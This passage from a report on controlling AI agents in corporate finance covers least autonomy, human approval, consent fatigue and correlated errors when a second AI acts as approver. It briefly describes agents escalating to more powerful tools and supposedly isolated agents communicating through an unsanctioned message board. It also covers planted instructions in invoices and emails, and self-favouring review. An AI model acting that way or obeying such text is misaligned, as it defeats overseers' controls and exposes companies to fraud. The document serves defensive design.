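*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) generalizes this idea. Least privilege concerns what an agent can access, while least autonomy concerns what can happen when its permissions combine with those of the agents it can influence. Influence is broader than direction, because an agent can affect a decision just by writing something the deciding agent will read.

Parisel draws the agents as points and adds an arrow from one to another if two conditions hold. The agents must have a point of contact, meaning either that they can communicate or that one can write to a place the other reads. Their combined actions must also reach far enough across the company to matter. The theory measures the distance between two resources by the smallest part of the organization that contains both:

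*distance* = *F* × 2^−(2*d* + 1)

Here *d* is the depth of that part in the organization chart, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 for how sensitive the resources are. In Parisel's example, the company is at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1 and their departments at depth 2. Before applying *F*, two resources in different divisions are 1/2 apart, two in different departments of one division are 1/8 apart, and two in different teams of one department are 1/32 apart. The company chooses a threshold, and there is an arrow only if the greatest relevant distance reaches it.

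An agent's *effective autonomy* is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy spans a greater distance than a set budget.
- The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
- Influence does not connect an agent that controls approval with an agent that benefits from it, or link areas that the company wants to keep apart.

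The last condition adds the most to the check of effective duties. In one of Parisel's cases, one agent puts evidence into a review queue, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release something to the first. Neither agent directs the other, and both stay within the budget, but this is still a problem under the theory because the agent that wants the release supplies the evidence for it. Parisel calls this a form of collusion, even though it requires no intent or secret agreement.

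The theory also treats communication between agents as two-way, since a sub-agent's reply can steer the agent that called it. In the accounts payable department, a planted sentence might deceive the bank-details agent into reporting that the payment was urgent, and the directing agent might pass this on to the payments agent. The table of effective duties above omits that route because it traces only instructions, not replies.

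However, Parisel's distances can miss the conflict in the worked example. If the mailbox, the supplier file and the payment system belong to different teams in the finance department, they are at most 2/32 = 0.0625 apart. This is below the threshold of 0.21875 in Parisel's illustration, so under the theory there would be no arrow from the directing agent. An agent with no permissions of its own would get an influence score of zero, however many powerful agents it could direct. A company could lower the threshold, but it would have to examine many more harmless connections. For a conflict within one department, the simpler check of effective duties seems more reliable.

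Parisel presents least autonomy as a complement to least privilege, for finding combinations that deserve review. The theory is illustrated with an example of ten agents but hasn't been tested on a company's real systems. It doesn't represent time or conditional approvals, so it can't show that a phone call before each change of bank details solves the problem. Its most useful lesson may be that companies should record what agents read from one another as well as whom they can instruct.

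### The people around the agent

The definition of effective duties applies to people too. A developer who can rewrite the directing agent's instructions without anyone's approval has all of that agent's effective duties, even if an ordinary access review shows that the developer has no finance permissions.

*Control 2.8*, from a catalog of controls for financial firms, says that no single individual should be able to initiate, approve and deploy an agent without independent review. COSO has a similar rule on separating configuration from approval.

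| Duty | Who should not also hold it | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the agent's instructions | The person who approves changes to them | The writer tells the agent to treat a certain account number as already verified |
| Changing the thresholds for automatic processing | The person who reviews the agent's output | The reviewer lets a false invoice through and then passes it |
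| Deploying a new version | The person who wrote it | A version that nobody else has read goes into use |
| Editing the conflict table or the list of permitted links | The owner of the agents they restrict | The owner deletes the entry that blocks an agent |

Acciarri and Sullivan recommend treating the software that routes work between agents as a critical business system, with its own access controls and change management. This makes sense because adding one route can give an agent a new duty without changing any permissions.

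A small company may not have enough people to fill every role in the table. A dynamic rule helps here too, because two administrators can both write and approve instructions as long as neither is allowed to approve their own changes.

### Why the model can't enforce the rule

Telling the directing agent never to pay a supplier whose bank details it has just asked to have changed may not keep the two duties apart. Microsoft warns that relying on prompts instead of hard limits on access leaves agents open to prompt injection. The agent may also lack the information it needs to obey, for example if another copy of it requested the change last week.

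The system that carries out the action should therefore enforce the rule. Microsoft recommends that each system check permissions again on every call rather than assume that the directing agent has done so. The payment system would then hold a forbidden payment even if every agent in the chain had asked for it.

In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for an investment fund. A language model chooses the next step in answering a portfolio manager's request, but ordinary software decides whether a trade may go ahead. When someone submits a trade, this software checks it against the fund's limits, which the request can't change. If the trade breaks a limit and the manager asks for an exception, the software holds the trade until another person with the right to grant exceptions approves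 it.

Yu and colleagues tested the rule by trying to approve such a trade in three ways. The software refused the portfolio manager, who had no right to grant exceptions. It also refused someone who had that right but had submitted the trade. It accepted the approval of a compliance officer who hadn't submitted the trade. The second refusal is dynamic separation of duties, since the person could submit trades and grant exceptions but couldn't do both for the same trade. The prototype recorded approved trades without placing them, so the test shows only that the rule worked as designed.

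*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) also provides some evidence from deliberate attacks. It tested a design that separated planning, approval, execution and audit, and ran inside a restricted environment. The design cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). The experiment didn't cover collusion between agents.

A rule enforced outside the model can still fail if the components share access. Yu and colleagues point out that separate components provide a security boundary only if their credentials, privileges and points of failure are also separate. If the bank-details agent and the payments agent run on one server and can read each other's keys, an attacker who controls either one can do both jobs. The approval software needs the same separation, because an agent that can read an approver's credential can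 approve its own request, and the payment system will record that as the approver's decision.

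## Requiring a person to approve an agent's action

Some actions are too risky for an agent to take alone, even if its permissions are narrow and it holds no conflicting duties. The usual safeguard is dual authorization, which requires two authorized parties to approve an action before it runs. Approval adds little protection unless the right person knows exactly what they are approving and has time to check it.

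### From proposal to execution

Suppose the supplier-records agent reads an email that asks for a new bank account for supplier 4471. A sound approval would have five steps:

1. The agent proposes an exact action, such as "change supplier 4471's account from the one ending 2207 to the one ending 9135". It has no permission to make the change itself.
2. The approval system sends the proposal to a qualified person with the evidence. This includes the full email, the date of the last payment to the old account, and the phone number already on file.
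3. The person approves or refuses. An approval covers this one change, works once and expires after, say, an hour.
4. A separate component, which the agent can't alter, checks that the action matches the approval and carries it out.
5. The system records the proposal, the evidence, the decision, the approver's name and the result.

| What the company leaves out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| An exact action | The approver agrees to "update supplier 4471", expecting a new address, and the agent changes the bank account |
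| A qualified person | The approver doesn't know that a new bank account calls for a phone call |
| The evidence | The approver sees only the agent's summary, which repeats the fraudster's story |
| The limit to one action | An approval for supplier 4471 also lets through a change for supplier 4472 |
| The limits on use and time | The agent makes an approved payment twice, or uses an approval after the facts have changed |
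| A separate component | The agent changes the account number after the approval, or skips the approval |
| The record | Nobody can later establish what the approver saw |

Some of these failures have happened in real systems. GitHub, a service where developers store and review code, used to combine approvals from separate proposals, so a change could be added to the code without an approved proposal of its own. GitHub announced the fix in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

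Agents that run commands on a computer often give users too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved an uninformative request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

The scope of an approval can also be hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When the check missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had already agreed to. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

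### Who counts as the second person

If a clerk tells an agent to change the account a supplier is paid into and then approves the change, only one person is involved. The log shows an agent proposing the change and a clerk approving it, but the agent was only doing what the clerk asked. A dishonest clerk could redirect the supplier's money this way without an accomplice.

What matters is how many people decided on this particular change:

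| Who asked for the work | Who approved the change | People who decided on it |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor, who specified the new account | Okafor | One |
| Okafor, who specified the new account | The head of accounts payable | Two |
| Okafor, who said only "work through these emails" | The head of accounts payable | One, because Okafor never considered the change |
| Nobody, because the agent answers emails overnight | A clerk the next morning | One |
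| Okafor, who specified the new account | The developer who writes the agent's instructions | Two, but the developer is partly checking their own work |

When an agent initiates an action on its own, a single approval means that only one person has considered it. NIST's dual authorization control requires two people, so an overnight change of bank details would need two approvers. A company may reasonably decide that one careful person is enough, but it shouldn't call this dual authorization.

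The second person must also be free to refuse. A junior clerk may find it hard to reject a change the department head requested, even if the software gives the clerk that power.

### Code review as a worked example

Software teams often require a second person to read new code before it goes into use. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and merging the request adds the change to the main code. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also writes code and opens pull requests.

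GitHub treats a person who assigns a task to Copilot much like the author of the resulting pull request. Developers can't approve their own pull requests, and GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* applies the same rule to the person who assigned the task. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the agent's changes list the same person as co-author, which records who requested the work.

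This is the right rule, but it applies only if the project requires approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several other optional protections. With one of them, GitHub records the exact changes a reviewer approved and cancels the approval if they are later altered. Without it, someone could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one. Another requires approval from the designated owner of the changed code, which helps to ensure that the reviewer is qualified.

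By default, administrators can bypass these rules. An agent using an administrator's login could presumably do the same, which is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

The rule also leaves a gap when a reviewer gives the agent instructions. Suppose Alice assigns a task to Copilot, and Bob reviews the result, tells Copilot to rewrite half of it and then approves the new version. Bob can approve it because he didn't assign the task, but nobody else has checked the half he asked for. GitHub has a setting that requires approval from someone other than the last person to submit changes, but Copilot submitted these, so Bob's approval still counts. A company could close the gap by requiring anyone who directs the agent's changes to have someone else review them.

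GitHub also requires a person's approval before Copilot's changes can start automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators have been able to turn this requirement off since March, as described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). The company acknowledges that waiting for approval slows the work and skipping it carries risks.

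Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a pull request requires, though this is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Copilot can also review code written by its own agent, as GitHub (2026) announced in August, so a company should check that these settings don't leave the person who assigned the task as the only human involved.

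### Too many requests to read

If a company's agents make 2,000 requests for approval a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours, which is full-time work for more than two people. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare two account numbers, but not to phone a supplier. If each request took ten minutes, the company would need more than 40 reviewers.

A company may let its reviewers hurry through approvals. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST compare the resulting consent fatigue to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends someone so many login confirmations that they eventually accept one. They argue that approving without thought undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. The record names a person who approved the action but may never have considered it.

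Users of Claude Code approve nearly every action they are asked to review. Anthropic reported the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave a figure of 97%.

Anthropic tested how carefully people check an agent's requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

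The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also comparing them with its own automated check, which did much better. But a real approver who has seen thousands of harmless requests may not be much more alert than a tester who has seen 50.

Many users let agents act without reviewing each action. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% by the time a user has had 750 sessions. Some of these users may have good reason to trust a tool that has worked well, but in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had turned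 on automatic approval.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the assistant's user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 excessive ones (40.3%). Only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was traveling, the lowest rate for any of the seven, while 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport.

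These participants stopped about 60% of the excessive actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is rough because the two groups did different tasks, but the gap has plausible explanations. Yan described each action in plain language, and the session was short. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas an approver in accounts payable might see one bad request in a thousand.

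Cutting the number of requests may not be enough to make people check more carefully. Yan had another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about. The groups aren't fully comparable, because each participant's rules determined which requests they saw. Participants in this group felt about as much in control as the others, even though they stopped fewer of the excessive actions.

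### What hospitals found about double-checking

Hospitals have much more experience with this kind of control. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it, but there is surprisingly little evidence that this works.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviews 13 studies found by searching five databases. Only two were randomized controlled trials (Patient Safety Solutions, *Double Check on Double Checks*, 2019), and seven tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors (NursingCenter, *Lit Review of Independent Double Checks*, 2019). Three studies were of good quality, and two of those found fewer errors with double-checking.

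Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that having two nurses check a medication is better than having one. Most of the studies that compared the two didn't establish whether the second nurse had checked independently, so the finding doesn't show that double-checking fails. In one older comparison, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medications with one checker and 2.12 with two, which is 29% lower. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the researchers who made that comparison doubted whether so small a difference mattered clinically.

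Westbrook and colleagues studied whether nurses' double-checks were independent by observing 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Most nurses carried out the required double-checks, but the checks were rarely independent. One nurse often "primed" the other by sharing information that could influence the other's answer. IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors* quotes the conclusion that primed checks brought no benefit over a single check.

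Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* reports that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. Those nurses may have been more careful to begin with, or had more time, but the result also fits the idea that people check better when they have a reason to.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone checked. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check list. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reviews the reasons nurses skip checks, which include interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low. All of these could apply to someone approving an agent's requests between other tasks.

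Some evidence is more favorable to double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked. ISMP replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that independent double checks should be used judiciously.

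An agent typically asks for approval by showing a person its proposed answer, often with a reason, which makes the review a primed check. For supplier 4471, the company could make the check independent by hiding the new account number from the approver. The approver would call the supplier on the phone number already on file, ask for the account number and type it in. The change would go through only if the typed number matched the agent's proposal. Clicking "Approve" without thinking would not complete this check, but the check might take ten minutes, so the company could use it for only a few actions.

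### Deciding which actions need approval

A company can save its reviewers' time by sorting actions into risk tiers. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) already decide what to permit based on factors such as an action's scope and risk, and they also care whether it can be undone. Anthropic's automated check uses similar tiers. It lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the current project freely, because the user can review project edits later, and it examines most other actions first.

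Here is how accounts payable might divide 2,000 actions a day. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Control | Actions a day | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and supplier records | Permissions and logging only | 1,200 | None |
| Changes that are easy to undo, such as a new postal address | The agent acts at once, and a person checks 35 of the changes afterward | 700 | 70 minutes |
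| Payments that match an order and a delivery | One person approves the day's list | 90 | 30 minutes |
| New bank details | A person phones the supplier before each change | 10 | 100 minutes |

The total is 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for a quick look at every action. Most of the time saved comes from not asking anyone to approve actions that are harmless or easy to fix.

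The six national cyber agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, also recommend sorting actions into tiers and requiring a person's approval only for those in the highest tier. Software outside the agent should assign the tier, because the agent could otherwise describe a new bank account as a minor correction.

A person can approve a plan, which is a list of actions such as the day's payments, instead of approving each action separately. Seeing the actions together makes it easier to notice patterns, such as three suppliers with the same bank account. People also seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some plans because they disagree with how the work would be done, so the 39% figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in a plan.

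Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. This is safe only if the plan lists exact actions and the component that executes them rejects any others. "Resolve the overdue invoices" isn't specific enough. If supplier 4471 needs new bank details halfway through, the agent should have to request separate approval.

Checking a random sample of the agent's actions afterward works well for faults that repeat. Suppose the agent makes 700 address changes a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and a person checks 35 at random each day. If the checker recognizes every mistake in the sample, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.98³⁵, or 51%, on the first day and 97% within five days. But if a fraudster has caused one bad change among the 700, the chance of finding it is only 5%. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard for bank details, where a single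 bad change can be costly and the money may be gone before anyone looks.

**Emergency access.** Waiting for a second person's approval can be dangerous. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes NIST's advice to consider this risk when public safety or the environment needs an immediate response. Suppose a fault in the payment system starts sending every payment twice at 3 a.m., and only one engineer is awake. The company could let a named engineer act alone for an hour, alert a second person immediately and, the next morning, review everything the engineer did.

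Agents shouldn't have emergency access. Several of the models that Yang and colleagues tested turned to more powerful tools when ordinary ones failed, and an agent might use emergency access the same way. It would be safer to let the agent pause payments without approval, since a person can restart them, and leave repairs to the engineer.

### Whether approval gives false assurance

Critics of routine approval argue that it can be worse than no approval. Resilient Cyber calls the human in the loop an illusion because so many approvals aren't real reviews. A company that believes a person checks everything may give its agents broader permissions. When something goes wrong, the employee who clicked "Approve" may take the blame for a decision that nobody had time to make properly.

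The case for mandatory approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. Logs and sampling can reveal a fraudulent payment, but it may be too late to recover the money. An approver who catches only some of the bad requests may still be worth paying for. At $50 an hour, spending 100 minutes a day on bank details costs about $21,000 a year. The reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss every five years or so, assuming a loss of $114,000, the ACFE's median for check and payment tampering. Glancing at all 2,000 actions would cost ten times as much, and the reviewers would probably be too tired to notice a bad request involving bank details.

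The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic has made automated checks the default for many users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The evidence supports requiring a person's approval for a few irreversible actions and dropping routine approval requests that people can't realistically examine.

A company should also measure how often its approvers catch bad requests. It could occasionally put a fake request in the queue, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and make sure approving it has no effect. The request might propose a new bank account for a supplier that never asked for one. If approvers accept half of these requests, the company shouldn't treat their approval as a reason to give the agent more access.

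## Using a second AI as the approver

If people approve half of the fake requests in a test, a company may wonder whether a second AI agent would do better at approving or refusing the first agent's proposals. The second agent is an independent check only if it takes no instructions or evidence from the first and notices mistakes that the first overlooks.

### Why a company would want one

Human approvers are slow, and their attention fades. A model can review the last request of the day as carefully as the first, at any hour, and a second reading of an invoice probably costs cents. Anthropic's automated check also did much better than its human testers.

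A model can also read every address change, while a person has time to check only a sample, which would probably miss a single fraudulent change. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), a report from an accounting conference, describes agents that audit every employee expense report, whereas people used to check small samples.

Reading every change is only useful if the second agent notices what the first one missed.

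### How much a second reviewer adds

The formula for two clerks also applies to two AI reviewers. If each misses a bad invoice with probability *p* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The second term is the extra risk from their tendency to miss the same invoices. Here is the result if each reviewer misses one bad invoice in ten (the numbers are illustrative):

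| Correlation (*r*) | Both miss a bad invoice | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Each reviewer's accuracy is the same in every row, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference between rows. A company has to give both reviewers the same set of known bad invoices and count how many both miss.

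Adding more AI reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a chain of AI checks in which some errors are hard for every checker to detect. With a correlation of 0.6, the model implies that about 5% of the bad invoices would get past all three reviewers in a chain of three, and 2.4% would still get past all ten in a chain of ten. If the ten reviewers were independent, one in ten billion would get past them all.

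### How often models make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. The models come from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

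The same study converts correlation into a number of independent judges. For *n* judges it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

By this measure, the three models provided as much independent information as 1.4 judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

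When two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

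In accounts payable, the company could let any reviewer block a payment instead of requiring a majority vote. A weak reviewer then couldn't outvote a good one, though it could raise a lot of false alarms.

An approver's work is closer to the task in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), where models had to find errors for themselves. The test used 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), with 150 errors planted in them. Opus 4.6 found 56 of the errors in a fresh session. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Opus 4.6 also found. Both models missed the other 65, or 43%. These counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. The figures are rough because the study was small and software matched the findings to the planted errors without a check by hand.

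| Study | Models | Task | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting events | 0.77 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | Relating two sentences | 0.39 |
| Song | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Finding planted errors | About 0.31 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | Choosing the better answer | 0.21 |

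Spiro's figure is the least comparable because the other studies count right and wrong answers. None of the tasks involved paying suppliers. Still, a company without its own figures would be unwise to assume a correlation near zero.

### When models rate their own work too highly

A model may also be biased in favor of its own output when reviewing it. In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names offers little protection, because revealing them changed the bias by only about 8%.

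The bias varies a lot between models. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers. A company can't tell which way its approver is biased without testing it.

These studies compared written answers, but *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examined actions, including actions on a computer. Models rated the same action as safer and more correct when they took it to be their own than when it was not attributed to them. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated. An agent that has just proposed a payment is therefore a particularly poor approver of it.

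Shared errors can look like favoritism. If a judge and the model it is checking both read a smudged 1 as a 7, the judge will mark that reading as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own company.

### Whether different developers, instructions or data help

Using a second model from another developer helps somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on another, so most of the agreement had other causes. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

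Song reports a clearer benefit. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better alone than Opus did reviewing its own work.

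Mixing strong and weak models reduces the overlap more. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. The drawback is that the small models made many more errors. For reviewers with different error rates *p* and *q*, the formula becomes

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

The leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small ones about 34%. By this formula, two leading models would both be wrong in 5.5% of cases and disagree in 11%. A leading model and a small one would both be wrong in 4.8% of cases and disagree in 35%. With the small model as the second AI, the company would catch slightly more errors, but someone would have to settle about three times as many disagreements.

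Changing a reviewer's instructions seems to make it better without making it more independent. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that adding one sentence telling two models to verify what they read roughly doubled the share of 145 planted errors they found. Hossain and colleagues found no difference in correlation between judges that shared a prompt style and judges that didn't. In the formula, an instruction to verify lowers *p* and may leave *r* unchanged.

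There is less evidence on training data, since developers rarely disclose it. Changing only the random seed in training is not enough, because two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained this way had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

A reviewer's judgment depends heavily on the evidence it can read at the time. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that had the source document with judges that didn't. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, every group with the document scored at least 0.775, and no group without it scored above 0.587. In a related test, the weakest judge with the document beat the strongest judge without it. An approver of supplier changes may therefore benefit more from access to the original email and the payment history than from a better model.

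### What else the two agents may share

Two different models can still make the same mistake if the second reads only the first one's summary of a fraudster's email. The approver needs the original email, although that also exposes it to any instruction planted there. Records that the fraudster can't influence, such as the supplier's previous invoices, are better evidence.

The agents may also share an operator. If accounts payable runs both, a manager with a backlog has a reason to make both lenient. If both depend on one provider, an outage or a faulty update can affect them at the same time. KPMG points out that a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it at once.

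An administrator who configures both agents can defeat the check by telling the first to propose payments to a certain account and the second to approve them. Using different models would not prevent this, because both would be following their instructions correctly. This is another reason to put someone outside accounts payable in charge of the approver's instructions.

The agents may even share a channel that nobody intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an August report in which METR and Redwood Research found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

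### A different model, a fixed rule or a person

A company that doesn't want two copies of one model to check each other has three main alternatives. It can use a different model, or a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as one that compares the invoice with the order. It can also run two models and send only their disagreements to a person.

| Problem | A different model | A fixed rule | A person who sees only disagreements |
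|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads $1,540 as $7,540 | Often catches it by reading the scan afresh | Catches it if there is an order to compare | Catches it if the second model read the scan correctly |
| A supplier sends the same invoice twice | Catches it if it can search past invoices | Catches it if the number, amount and supplier match | Catches it if only one model noticed |
| An invoice contains a planted instruction to skip the checks | May obey it too | Is unaffected, because it compares only numbers and codes | Never sees it if both models obey |
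| A fraudster emails new bank details | Has little to go on if the email is convincing | Can't recognize the lie, but can hold every change for a phone call | Never sees it if both models accept the email |
| A real supplier bills for consulting it never did | May notice an unusual amount | Stops it if the company requires proof of delivery | Sees it only if one model is suspicious |

A fixed rule's errors are the most independent of the agent's, because the rule shares no training with the agent and persuasive text can't change its result. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consulting firm Uniqus Consultech, bases its accounts payable controls largely on such rules. In its design, ordinary software matches invoices to orders and deliveries and checks for duplicates. A change of bank details requires independent verification and a hold before the next payment run.

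A fixed rule can only check what its author thought to include. It can't judge whether a consultant's report was worth $40,000, and it may pass a duplicate invoice that has a new number. It also won't catch the agent's error if both rely on the same incorrect supplier file. A different model is most useful for what the rules can't handle, such as messy documents and explanations that don't quite make sense.

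Sending a person only the cases where two models disagree saves a lot of time, but fewer disagreements can mean that more errors are getting past both models. Suppose two models each check the same 1,000 bad invoices and miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, they disagree on 180 invoices and both miss 10. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, they disagree on only 72 and both miss 64, more than six times as many.

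Using many models would reveal more of the errors. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who saw every disagreement could have corrected nearly all the errors. But the company would have to run 15 models, and the person might have a long queue of disagreements to review.

A less demanding remedy is to have the person also check a random sample of the cases on which two models agree. People seem to notice different things than models do. In a case study in *PRISM* (2026), an AI reviewer and several human reviewers examined the same research paper. The AI alone found nine valid flaws, the people alone found another nine, and both found two more. All 20 flaws were minor and the study covered only one paper, so this is weak evidence that a person's errors overlap less with a model's than a second model's would.

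For accounts payable, it is probably best to apply the fixed rules to everything first. A different model could then read the invoices that pass, and a person could settle any disagreements between the models and check a sample of the invoices on which they agree. A person should review new bank details whether or not the models agree.

### Where professional guidance accepts a second model

Finance bodies call this kind of comparison multi-model validation. COSO lists it among five approaches that reflect emerging practice and describes it as comparing outputs "across independent AI models or deterministic benchmark algorithms". The comparison can therefore use a fixed rule instead of a second model. COSO leaves companies to decide whether two models are independent enough.

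FEI, an association of finance executives, recommends comparing the main AI system with an independent "challenger" model. This is one of four approaches that its framework lets companies use alone or in combination, which is unusually permissive, although the framework also emphasizes human oversight. The people who wrote it include controllers and chief accounting officers at large companies, who know the work well but would benefit from cheaper controls.

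The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors in the UK, accepts that one model can review another's work, or even its own if the instructions give the reviewer different priorities. The finding that one sentence can double error detection supports using same-model review, but the correlation studies suggest that it isn't very independent. The guidance covers tools that audit firms build for their own work, and it keeps human review and rule-based checks alongside the models. It doesn't cover an agent that releases a company's money.

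Using a second AI as the approver is less accepted where a mistake would be serious. COSO wants human involvement in proportion to the risk, and suggests keeping AI assistance separate from the authoritative decision in areas of significant impact. At a conference KPMG reported on, Alphabet's controller listed a second model as one of five possible controls, while a US Securities and Exchange Commission staff accountant said that human judgment remains essential. Uniqus Consultech allows "human or other independent review" of matters of judgment, which could include a model, but says no agent should be able to change bank details without independent authorization.

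NIST's dual authorization still requires two people, and the six national cyber agencies want a person's approval for high-stakes actions even when several AI agents agree.

A company can follow all of this guidance by letting the second model block an action but not release it. Wrongly blocking a change to supplier 4471's bank details only leads to an unnecessary phone call, while wrongly approving it may lose the company money.

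## Tracing an action to someone who answers for it

Some bad actions will get past every control. The company then has to find out what happened, and someone has to answer for it. A clerk who makes a bad change knows who asked for it and can lose a job over it, so one conversation may settle most of this. But when an agent makes the change, the company has to establish separately which agent acted, who authorized the action and who bears the consequences.

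### Three questions with separate answers

Suppose an agent changed supplier 4471's bank account and the company then paid $40,000 to a fraudster. An investigator could answer any two of the three questions and still be unable to answer the third.

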